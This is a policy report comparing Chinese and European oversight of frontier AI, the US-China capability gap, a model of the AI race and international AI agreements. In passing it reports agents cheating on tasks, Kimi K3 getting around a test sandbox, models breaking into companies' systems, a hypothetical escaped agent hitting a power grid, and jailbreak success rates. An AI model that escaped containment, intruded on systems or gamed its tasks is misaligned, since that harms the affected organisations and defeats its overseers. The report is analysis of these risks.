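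DeepSeek published safety results in its September 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, rating the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with that of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* listed three further developments: a new safety department at ByteDance, measures by DeepSeek against agents that cheat on their tasks, and limits on Kimi's usefulness for cyberattacks.

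Concordia AI also runs a risk monitor that tests models from 15 developers worldwide, including OpenAI and DeepSeek, for cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control (*10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*). In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, the monitor's risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. The monitor also covers American models, so these trends describe the whole industry, but they suggest that the reassuring Shanghai results of 2025 are out of date.

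### What outside testers have found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, from hijacking webcams to romance fraud, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them (Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI*). In another test, CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards, and DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

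The finding that Chinese safeguards against misuse are weak is probably sound. It calls for some caution, because CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China and the Just Security article argues for restricting Chinese models, but testers with other interests have found much the same. *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian think tank ASPI, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute could get past DeepSeek's cybersecurity guardrails simply by asking again. The Chinese state-affiliated think tank that gave loss of control a low priority also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

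There is less evidence on loss of control, and it suggests a smaller difference between the two countries. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a sandbox at the AI Security Institute in August, CNA reports, but American models had already broken into real companies' systems that summer.

### Models that anyone can download

China's rules are weakest for open-weight models, in which its developers specialise. Developers have to file only if they provide a service to the public, and Zhao points out that publishing weights may not clearly count as one. Most also run a chatbot and have to file for that, but the content tests apply to the chatbot with its filters in place. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without those filters.

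In its 2026 framework, TC260 notes that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models for being hard for outsiders to audit. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) credited the framework's previous version with taking the misuse of open models seriously, but found its remedies unsatisfying.

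Beijing let companies publish DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in doing so. They may also have had no settled procedure for stopping a release that was not a public service. In talks with developers in the summer of 2026, commerce ministry officials considered options as far-reaching as barring public release, according to the American think tank CNAS (2026). Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* points to signs of a graded system, in which riskier models would face stricter rules.

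In August, before the government acted, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. The company presented the model as a help to defenders and said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or highly severe (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). The delay shows that a Chinese developer can take such a risk seriously, but another company could have published a similar model immediately.

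### Europe and China compared

| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model's capability, which the law presumes to be high above 10^25 training operations | Offering a generative AI service to the public in mainland China |
| Duties before release | Test for systemic risks and reduce them; no permission needed | Pass a security assessment and complete a filing; the regulator can withhold clearance |
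| Internal use | Disputed | Outside the 2023 measures if the company offers no public service |
| Outside testing | The AI Office can test a model or appoint experts to do so | Officials try out chatbots and can inspect training data and algorithms; no outside evaluator has a continuing role in the laboratory |
| Incident reporting | Developers report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay | Companies report illegal content, and network operators report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours; a four-tier response guideline for AI incidents is voluntary |
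| Penalties | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model | Up to 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law; suspension of the service |
| Transparency | Public summary of training data; risk reports go to the AI Office | Public list of cleared services; assessments go to the regulator |
| Independence from development goals | Partial: the Commission also promotes European AI, but courts can overrule it | Weak: the agencies that write the rules also promote and finance the industry |

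China regulates public release more strictly than Europe does, but Europe has stricter rules for the model itself. If Blue Heron trained a powerful model for hacking and sold it only to a few companies, China's filing rules would not apply, because the service would not be public. Selling the same model in the EU would trigger the full duties for systemic risk. A small chatbot for schoolchildren would need clearance in China, but in Europe its model would not be subject to the rules for the most powerful models.

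Both systems are weak inside the laboratory, where the summer's incidents happened. The Commission can at least argue that the AI Act covers a developer's internal risks, whereas China's 2023 measures exclude companies that develop a model without offering it to the public. China's cybersecurity reporting rules, which took effect in November 2025, give most companies four hours to report an incident, but the duty falls on whoever operates the affected network. A Chinese equivalent of Hugging Face would therefore have to report a break-in, but it is less clear that the developer of the escaped agent would have to.

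The Chinese fines are small. A fine of 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, is roughly 0.01% of what DeepSeek raised in its second funding round. Breaches of the personal data law can bring larger fines, up to 5% of annual turnover. Losing permission to operate would be far worse for a developer than either fine.

### The state as investor and regulator

Yu sums up Chinese AI policy with an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." The same government also oversees the safety of the models those enterprises build. The industry ministry helped set up the national AI fund that owns voting shares in DeepSeek. It also issued the 2023 measures with six other agencies, and it has authority over CAICT, which tests models for safety. The state planning agency, which steers industrial policy, signed the measures too. The Cyberspace Administration is more separate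 from the funding, but it is also the office of a Party commission, and the Party wants the economy to adopt AI quickly.

The money is probably a minor problem, because the fund's stake in DeepSeek is so small. Political goals matter more, and officials have already softened the rules once to serve them. The first draft of the 2023 measures would have required all training data to comply with the state's information controls and reflect "core socialist values". According to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, this requirement would have set Chinese companies back by months. Officials never put it into effect. Having relaxed political control of training data to help the industry, they could well relax precautions against dangers they consider remote.

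However, Beijing has repeatedly hurt companies it wanted to succeed. It delayed chatbot launches in 2023, and its 2021 crackdown on technology firms cost investors a lot of money. A state also has a reason for caution that a private investor lacks, because it has to deal with the consequences if a model helps someone shut down a power grid.

The European Commission has a milder version of the same conflict, since its AI Office both supervises developers and promotes European AI. Most of the frontier developers it supervises are American, so critics more often suspect it of being too hard on them than too soft. Developers can also challenge the Commission's decisions in court, and members of the European Parliament and journalists can question those decisions in public.

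Chinese regulators face much less of that scrutiny, which matters most after an accident. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously and is planning much more regulation. But in the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she thinks a major security incident could end Beijing's tolerance of open-weight releases. She expects the government would clamp down before sharing what had happened, as it did with COVID-19.

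## How large China's capability gap is and how it affects the race

China's light oversight of dangerous capabilities matters more to other countries the more capable its models are. Most estimates put the best Chinese models four to ten months behind the best American ones, and the gap probably widened in the autumn of 2026. Whether an American slowdown would close it depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American models, which nobody has measured well.

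### From index points to months

The research group Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch uses a statistical model to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability, choosing the values that best predict the actual scores. This lets it compare models tested on different benchmarks. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

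Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap was never less than four months or more than 14. At the end of 2025 the best American model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154.0, and the best Chinese one, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored 145.3. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the difference converts to months as follows:

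(154.0 − 145.3) ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7.5 months

Each point corresponds to a little under a month. Epoch's range for Qwen3-Max is 139.8 to 153.2, so the true gap could easily have been several months larger or smaller.

The same conversion overstates the gap for November 2026. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) used preliminary results to calculate a score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July. The difference of 18.5 points converts to about 16 months. But the American frontier had passed 155.5 in about February, nine months before Fable 5.2 came out, and has since risen at nearly 25 points a year, not the 14 that the conversion assumes. The gap may be shorter than nine months, because Moonshot has a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

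"Months behind" can also mean either how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability or how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present ability. For Kimi K3 in July, scaling01 put the first figure at about five months. For the second, judging by Moonshot's and Z.ai's recent progress, scaling01 expected a Chinese model to match Mythos Preview nearly nine months after its announcement. Anyone planning a slowdown needs the second figure, because it estimates how long only one side will have a dangerous ability, but it is less certain because it is a forecast. The forecasting group Sentinel gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160, roughly Fable 5's level, by March 2027.

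### Government tests

In April 2026 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's technical report had estimated three to six months, according to AI Central's *A week of new models*. DeepSeek compared the model with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, while CAISI considered it closer to GPT-5. The exception was mathematics, where CAISI found that it nearly matched the best American models. CAISI also reported that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the agency may have a political agenda and notes that an independent index showed a steady gap at the time.

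British tests of hacking ability point to a somewhat smaller gap. The AI Security Institute found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June, was four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. It matched an American model from February on short tasks, but only one from the previous November on longer attacks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, later put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. These results don't show that the hacking gap is closing.

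In July the British and American governments tested Kimi K3 together, with the American models' safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used the same 32-step simulated network attack that Mythos Preview had been the first to complete. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. The testers also gave the models 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The best American models could use about 20 of them to take full control of the target program, while Kimi K3 could not do so with any.

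However, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts in April, and Anthropic withheld that model from the public. Moonshot planned to let anyone download Kimi K3 within 11 days of announcing it. A country whose models are behind on average can therefore still be the first to make a dangerous ability freely available.

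### Why the estimates differ

In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's 2026 AI Index also found the gap had largely closed. A small percentage gap can hide a long delay. If one model answers 93% of a test's questions correctly and another answers 90%, the leader may have passed 90% many months earlier.

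Developers can train on published benchmark questions, perhaps without meaning to, which is another reason China's gap may look smaller than it is. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* describes an analysis by Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, which found Chinese models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a testing firm, rebuilt its index so that 60% of it came from private tests or tests with hidden answers. The gap between the best American model and the best open-weight model, which was Chinese, grew from 3 points to 12. No model had become worse, so the old tests had probably overstated the Chinese models' abilities.

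New benchmarks can also mislead in comparisons over time. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring every past model on a single set of tests, because each test suits the models of a particular era. A test that separated models well in 2024 may now be too easy to do so.

The size of the gap also varies by subject. Kimi K3 took first place in a popular test of website design, ahead of Fable 5. It was also among the best at writing kernels, the small programs that determine how efficiently a chip runs a model. That skill is especially valuable to a developer with few chips. But K3 solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level math questions, while some American models scored close to 90%, The Decoder reports.

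Public scores leave out models that companies have not released. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it, so the American lead that spring was larger than public scores showed. Chinese companies have unreleased models too. ByteDance is training a model with as many as 10 trillion parameters, according to a Financial Times report that cites unnamed sources and was relayed by Mint. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, and industry estimates put Mythos 5 at about 8 trillion. A larger model is not necessarily more capable, but the report makes it less safe to assume that the present gap will last.

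The capability gap can shrink or reverse when cost is taken into account. Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in one public ranking while costing 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In Artificial Analysis' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest, which cost a tenth as much. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, so a customer who runs the American model at low effort to save money may get worse results than from the Chinese one. For a company choosing software, this can matter more than a lead of some months on a capability index. It matters less for military planning or the most dangerous uses, where a government would pay for maximum effort.

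The gap is still considerable on practical work. One benchmark tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's change. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 46% of the tasks, while the best open-weight model, a small one from DeepSeek, passed 28%.

### Chips

A shortage of advanced chips is probably the main reason China remains behind. Developers need chips to train models, test research ideas and serve customers, so a shortage slows all three. Qian calls the volume of advanced chips and memory the binding constraint on Chinese computing power.

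American export controls limited which chips could go to China, but Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. The Business Times, citing unnamed people, reported that the Chinese AI developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that Z.ai, another Chinese developer, has already delayed its releases.

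Tom's Hardware suggests that the curbs, together with better defences against distillation, could widen the gap to about nine months, from the current three to six. That is plausible, but the rule is barely two weeks old, and models released this year mostly reflect the chips available earlier. The gap between Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis' index has already reached 18 points, 65 to 47, but this came from a new American model and is not evidence of the rule's effect.

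Export controls also give Chinese companies a reason to use domestic chips. AI Central reports that DeepSeek trained V4 on chips from Huawei and Cambricon, but Huawei said only that its chips had supported the model. If DeepSeek did train a model of that size mostly on Chinese chips, the United States can delay Chinese developers but probably cannot stop them. The controls may also speed up the Chinese chip industry's growth by giving it customers who have no other supplier.

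### Distillation

On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, had made a similar charge in an April memo and later accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model, according to The Decoder. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique. That description is fair, and distillation is not itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

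Accounts conflict on how much distillation helps. Reuters reported in November that one unnamed US official called it the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi thinks distillation from Claude, probably mostly from Fable, clearly contributed to Kimi K3 but doesn't come close to fully explaining it.

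The dates suggest that Fable's part in Kimi K3 was small. Because of the June order, outsiders had been able to use Fable 5 for only about 18 days when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. That was long enough for some late training but not for building a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. Moonshot could have used older Claude models for much longer. Kimi K3 was also almost exactly on the existing Chinese trend, so there is no sudden jump to attribute to Fable.

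Since the autumn of 2025, leading Chinese developers have climbed Artificial Analysis' index faster than American ones. According to scaling01, distillation is one possible cause, but following a known approach is also easier than finding a new one, and companies can train their models for well-known tests.

American companies have been making distillation harder. Anthropic put code into its programming tool, Claude Code, to detect users in China or at Chinese laboratories. After a developer discovered the code, Alibaba banned its staff from using the tool and Anthropic promised to remove the code, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*. Anthropic has since strengthened its other defences, and companies increasingly hide the reasoning a model produces before it answers, which is especially useful for distillation. If distillation matters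 as much as US officials think, the next Chinese models should fall further behind. But the new chip rule could have the same effect at the same time, so it would be hard to tell which was responsible.

### Talent, electricity and data

Qian's reasons for doubting that China's engineers, power stations and data will soon give it the lead mostly hold up.

Several Chinese laboratories have leaders who returned from the United States, such as Yang Zhilin of Moonshot. But 87 of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. Researchers from China make up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. These figures are good evidence against a brain drain from America, but weaker evidence about engineers who trained in China and never left, who may be the larger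 source of new talent for Chinese companies.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, although industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Cheap power helps a company run older, less efficient chips in greater numbers, but it cannot replace chips. The advantage will therefore stay limited until China can make or buy many more of them.

China's supposed advantage in data is even weaker. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and apps such as WeChat block outside crawlers from their users' posts. Developers in both countries therefore start with much the same internet text, which is mostly Western. The later stages of training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from graded answers, also matter more than they did. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that these stages will take up 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing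 by late 2026, up from 5% in early 2024. These stages need specialised material that surveillance cameras and government records do not supply.

### A model of the race

A small gap is dangerous mainly because it may tempt developers to neglect safety. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied that temptation mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams try to build the first very powerful AI, and only one can win. The outcome depends on the number of teams and on four other things:

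- *Capability.* Each team has a level of skill, *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum.
- *Safety.* Each team chooses a level of precaution, *s*, from 0 to 1. Precautions slow it down, so its final score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.
- *Hostility.* Winning safely is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. At *e* = 1, a team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.
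- *Information.* Teams may know everyone's capability, only their own, or nobody's.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows that the leader is ahead by a gap of *g*. The trailing team can overtake by taking fewer precautions, and the leader can respond by dropping some of its own. They stop when the trailing team would rather let the leader win than take any more risk. The leader then chooses:

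*s* = *g* ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1

With a capability gap of 0.3 and complete hostility, the leader's safety is only 0.3, so there is a 70% chance of disaster. If hostility falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If hostility is 0.3 or lower, the leader can maintain full safety. Washington could therefore make the race safer by reducing hostility as well as by widening its lead.

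More surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. Suppose both teams are completely hostile and their capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If they know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals the gap, which averages one-third, so the chance of disaster rises to about 67%. A team that knows its rival is close can see that a little more risk would decide the race, whereas without that knowledge the same risk improves its chances only slightly.

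Taken literally, this would make published comparisons of American and Chinese AI systems dangerous. But the model only covers information about who is ahead, and it assumes everyone already knows how likely a disaster is. In reality people disagree about how likely it is, and evidence of danger could make both sides more careful, as it does the side that is behind in the KU Leuven preprint.

The model also assumes that teams choose their precautions once and cannot bargain or react to each other's releases, although real developers release new AI systems every few weeks or months. It assumes that one winner takes everything, but nothing so far shows that the real race will end that way. In the model, safety work always slows a team down, even though customers may prefer a reliable product. Because teams in the model cannot copy each other, a leader that slows down never slows its follower.

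### How long a lead would last

An invented example can show how much copying matters. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead, the historical average on Epoch's index, and slows to half speed. The lead lasts for:

lead ÷ (follower's speed − leader's speed)

Suppose the leader is 7 months ahead and slows to half speed. If the follower keeps its full speed, it catches up in 7 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 14 months. But if half of the follower's speed comes from copying the leader, that portion also halves. The follower then slows to 0.75 of its full speed and takes 7 ÷ (0.75 − 0.5) = 28 months to catch up.

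The last two rows of the table add a follower short of chips and another whose government responds by spending more. The right-hand column shows how much longer the leader takes to make the same progress than it would at full speed.

| Invented case | Follower's speed | Lead lasts | Time gained for safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | 1.00 | 14 months | 7 months |
| Half its speed comes from copying | 0.75 | 28 months | 14 months |
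| No copying, but fewer chips | 0.80 | 23 months | 12 months |
| No copying, and extra state spending | 1.25 | 9 months | 5 months |

The 14 months in the second row would cover the extra year or so of safety research that Amodei wants, but the leader would have to use up its whole lead to get them. A government that insisted on keeping a three-month lead would gain only eight months.

Which row is closest to the truth depends mostly on how much Chinese progress comes from American models and published methods. The best test would be to watch Chinese releases after American ones become scarcer or harder to distill. It also depends on chip supply, which determines how fast Chinese developers could progress on their own, and on whether American companies slow their training or only their releases. The American lead could grow if they slow only releases.

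Which gap matters also depends on what a slowdown is meant to prevent. For cyberattacks, the six- or seven-month gap on hacking tests is more relevant than the gap on a general index. For runaway self-improvement, the relevant gap is in AI research, which none of these benchmarks measures directly.

### Whether European rules slow development

European rules could delay the training of frontier models, delay their release in Europe, or add testing without causing delay. Only a delay in training or a worldwide delay in release would significantly affect the race with China.

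No frontier developer is known to have postponed a training run because of the AI Act. Epoch's index kept rising after the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and Fable 5.2 set its record three months after enforcement started. This is weak evidence that the Act has not slowed development, since nobody knows how fast the index would have risen without it, but it rules out a large and obvious slowdown.

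The Act might affect Europe's own developers more, but it cannot be the main cause of Mistral's gap with OpenAI, which existed before those duties began. In May 2025, Mistral Medium 3 scored 134.9 on Epoch's index, about 12 points below OpenAI's o3. Investors may have been cautious because they knew the rules were coming, but no measurement separates that effect from the effects of Mistral's smaller budget and shortage of computing power.

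Delayed releases in Europe are much better documented, though most involved laws other than the AI Act. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but in the EU only in July, after questions from Ireland's data protection regulator. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after their American launch, and blamed the EU's competition rules for digital markets. Both decisions, and Meta's over its Llama models, came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after those duties began to apply, on the same day in Europe as elsewhere.

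In 2026 the US government was responsible for the clearest government delays to frontier releases. The June order cut off customers worldwide from Fable 5 for almost three weeks, and The News International reports that US officials asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only as a preview for selected partners. ENISA's long wait for Mythos 5 was also due more to Anthropic and the US government than to European law.

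It is harder to establish whether the Act adds testing without delaying releases. scaling01 suggests that American laboratories' more thorough safety testing could add about a month to China's apparent progress, but that is a guess and does not isolate the effect of European requirements. No one has measured how many days the Act adds to a release. To do so, the AI Office would need to know when developers finished training each model, completed its tests and released it inside and outside Europe, which it could ask in its requests for information.

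## What the divergence does to international agreements on AI

European rules cannot restrict a model that an American or Chinese company trains and uses at home, so slowing all the leading developers would take an agreement between governments. Europe and China have backed many of the same texts, including some that Washington refused, which suggests they are not so far apart that such an agreement is close to hopeless. However, few of those texts call for specific action.

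### Who signed what

| Text | EU | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Council of Europe convention, open since September 2024 | Signed | Not yet eligible | Signed |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Signed | Signed | Refused |
| UN resolution creating a scientific panel and a global dialogue, August 2025 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
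| Appointment of the UN panel, February 2026 | European governments voted for | Voted for | Voted against |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed |

Europe and China took the same side in five of these seven cases, and the United States took the opposite side from both in two. The contents of the agreements matter more than this count. At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm, by accident or on purpose. In Seoul six months later, ministers agreed to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. China took part but did not sign. It did sign the Paris statement, which dealt mostly with access to AI, jobs and energy use. The New Delhi declaration attracted 86 countries with general principles and voluntary measures.

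China has joined statements of principle but not the Seoul statement, which came closest to a safety standard. These are very few cases, and China may have had other reasons for staying out. Europe was also divided. Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, saying it was vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has the only binding treaty in the table. When it opened the treaty for signature, its secretary general hoped that ratifications would follow quickly, according to JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024). The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect. It had none by August 2026, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. China had no part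 in the drafting and can join only by invitation once the treaty is in effect. The treaty protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law but leaves out national defence, so it would do little about cyberattacks or loss of control even if everyone ratified it.

The UN's two AI bodies involve all member states but have little power. A panel of 40 scientists reviews evidence about civilian AI. The General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The global dialogue, an annual meeting of governments, first met in July 2026. Magliveras points out that neither body can produce binding law and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

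The United States and China have taken the same position on AI weapons, against much of Europe. At a conference in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed principles on human responsibility for military AI, but the United States and China both declined.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also founded its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more followed within weeks. SESEC, an office that monitors Chinese standards for European standards bodies, lists 16 members in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe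 (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia) in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). No EU country has joined, but Serbia and Georgia are candidates for EU membership, and Georgia has also signed the Council of Europe convention.

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members have nearly half of the world's population. The share is closer to 40% according to population figures, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of the members' combined population.

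WAICO's agreement limits it to civilian AI. Magliveras lists its functions as matching countries that need AI with suppliers, training people, encouraging open-source development, and aligning strategies, rules and technical standards. None of these functions allows it to test a model, inspect a laboratory or penalise a company. A Council of all members takes decisions by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of those voting. A quorum is two-thirds of the members, so with 37 members, 25 could meet and 17 of them could pass a decision.

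The WAICO agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras warns that if other states are slow to ratify, the organization could begin as little more than a bilateral arrangement. It was still settling its leadership in August.

Xi called WAICO's creation an answer to the Global South, and in the same speech promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave the launch some outside legitimacy. He said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

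European specialists disagree about what WAICO is for. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of short opinions, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 describes it as a parallel institution that will make state control of information seem normal. He thinks Europe should treat Serbia's membership as a warning. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, thinks it is a mistake to begin with norms. On present evidence, she sees WAICO mostly as a container for projects China already runs with individual countries, and she expects Chinese standards to spread more through Chinese models and infrastructure than through documents.

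Blablová's account fits the treaty better, since most of WAICO's functions concern supply and training. But a country that runs its public services on Qwen or DeepSeek has a reason to vote with China when the UN discusses AI, so what she describes would also give China much of the influence that Caster fears. She adds that American policy on access to frontier models has changed so often that China may look like the more predictable partner.

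A Chinese research institute describes two paths for the world, an open, inclusive one through the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) and an American one of export controls and exclusive groups (PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026)). Europe fits neither, because it has binding law, wants small groups for technical work, and supports the UN bodies that the United States opposes.

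### What the EU and China discuss with each other

The EU and China have held a High-Level Digital Dialogue since 2020. When it met in Beijing in September 2023, the European side explained the AI Act, then still a draft, and the most concrete result was a plan on the safety of products sold online. The two sides opened a separate channel on cross-border data in August 2024. Neither channel has led to a known agreement on testing frontier models or on warning each other about accidents. France went a little further on its own in May 2024, when Emmanuel Macron and Xi Jinping issued a joint declaration on AI governance.

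The Commission's most direct contact with China on frontier AI may now be its requests for information to Chinese developers. The AI Office can learn something about a company's models from these requests, but they do not put it in touch with the Chinese officials who could stop a release. Demanding answers from Chinese companies is also a poor way to start a partnership with China.

### The channel for AI incidents

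The United States and China have talked more, and at a higher level. Xi and Trump met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the first meeting, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*.

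In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the US and Chinese governments notify each other of serious AI incidents. *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Trump then wrote, on the morning of the summit, that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that the Department of Justice was a sufficient guardrail. At his White House welcome, Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

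Despite Trump's post, the leaders reached a modest agreement, and both governments put it in writing. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that announced a channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. China's foreign ministry listed both in its eight-point account. It did not adopt Trump's preferred name for AI, saying only that it respected the American wording (Mint's *US-China AI hotline*).

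Trump did not agree to a slowdown. He told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). That lead is longer than most estimates. If Trump is right, the United States has more room to slow down than Amodei assumes, but Trump sees the lead as a reason not to open up to China at all.

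By mid-November the channel had a purpose, but neither government had said publicly who would staff it, which incidents would count or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent expected the November talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary listed neither.

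These gaps matter because a warning about AI is easy to misread. Suppose an American AI agent escapes during a test and enters the computers of a Chinese power company, and the US government sends an alert saying it was an accident. Chinese officials must quickly decide whether to believe this, even though a deliberate attack might look identical and come with the same excuse. Christopher LaRoche, who has written about the channel for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, notes that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no shared understanding of how to respond.

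Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September result may be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would settle for a conversation about how each country sees the risks (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

### Three accounts of Shenzhen

It is unclear whether officials held a working session of the dialogue in November. As of 17 November, two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, neither government had announced a date for one, and The Korea Times had interpreted the promised exchange as the leaders' own meeting.

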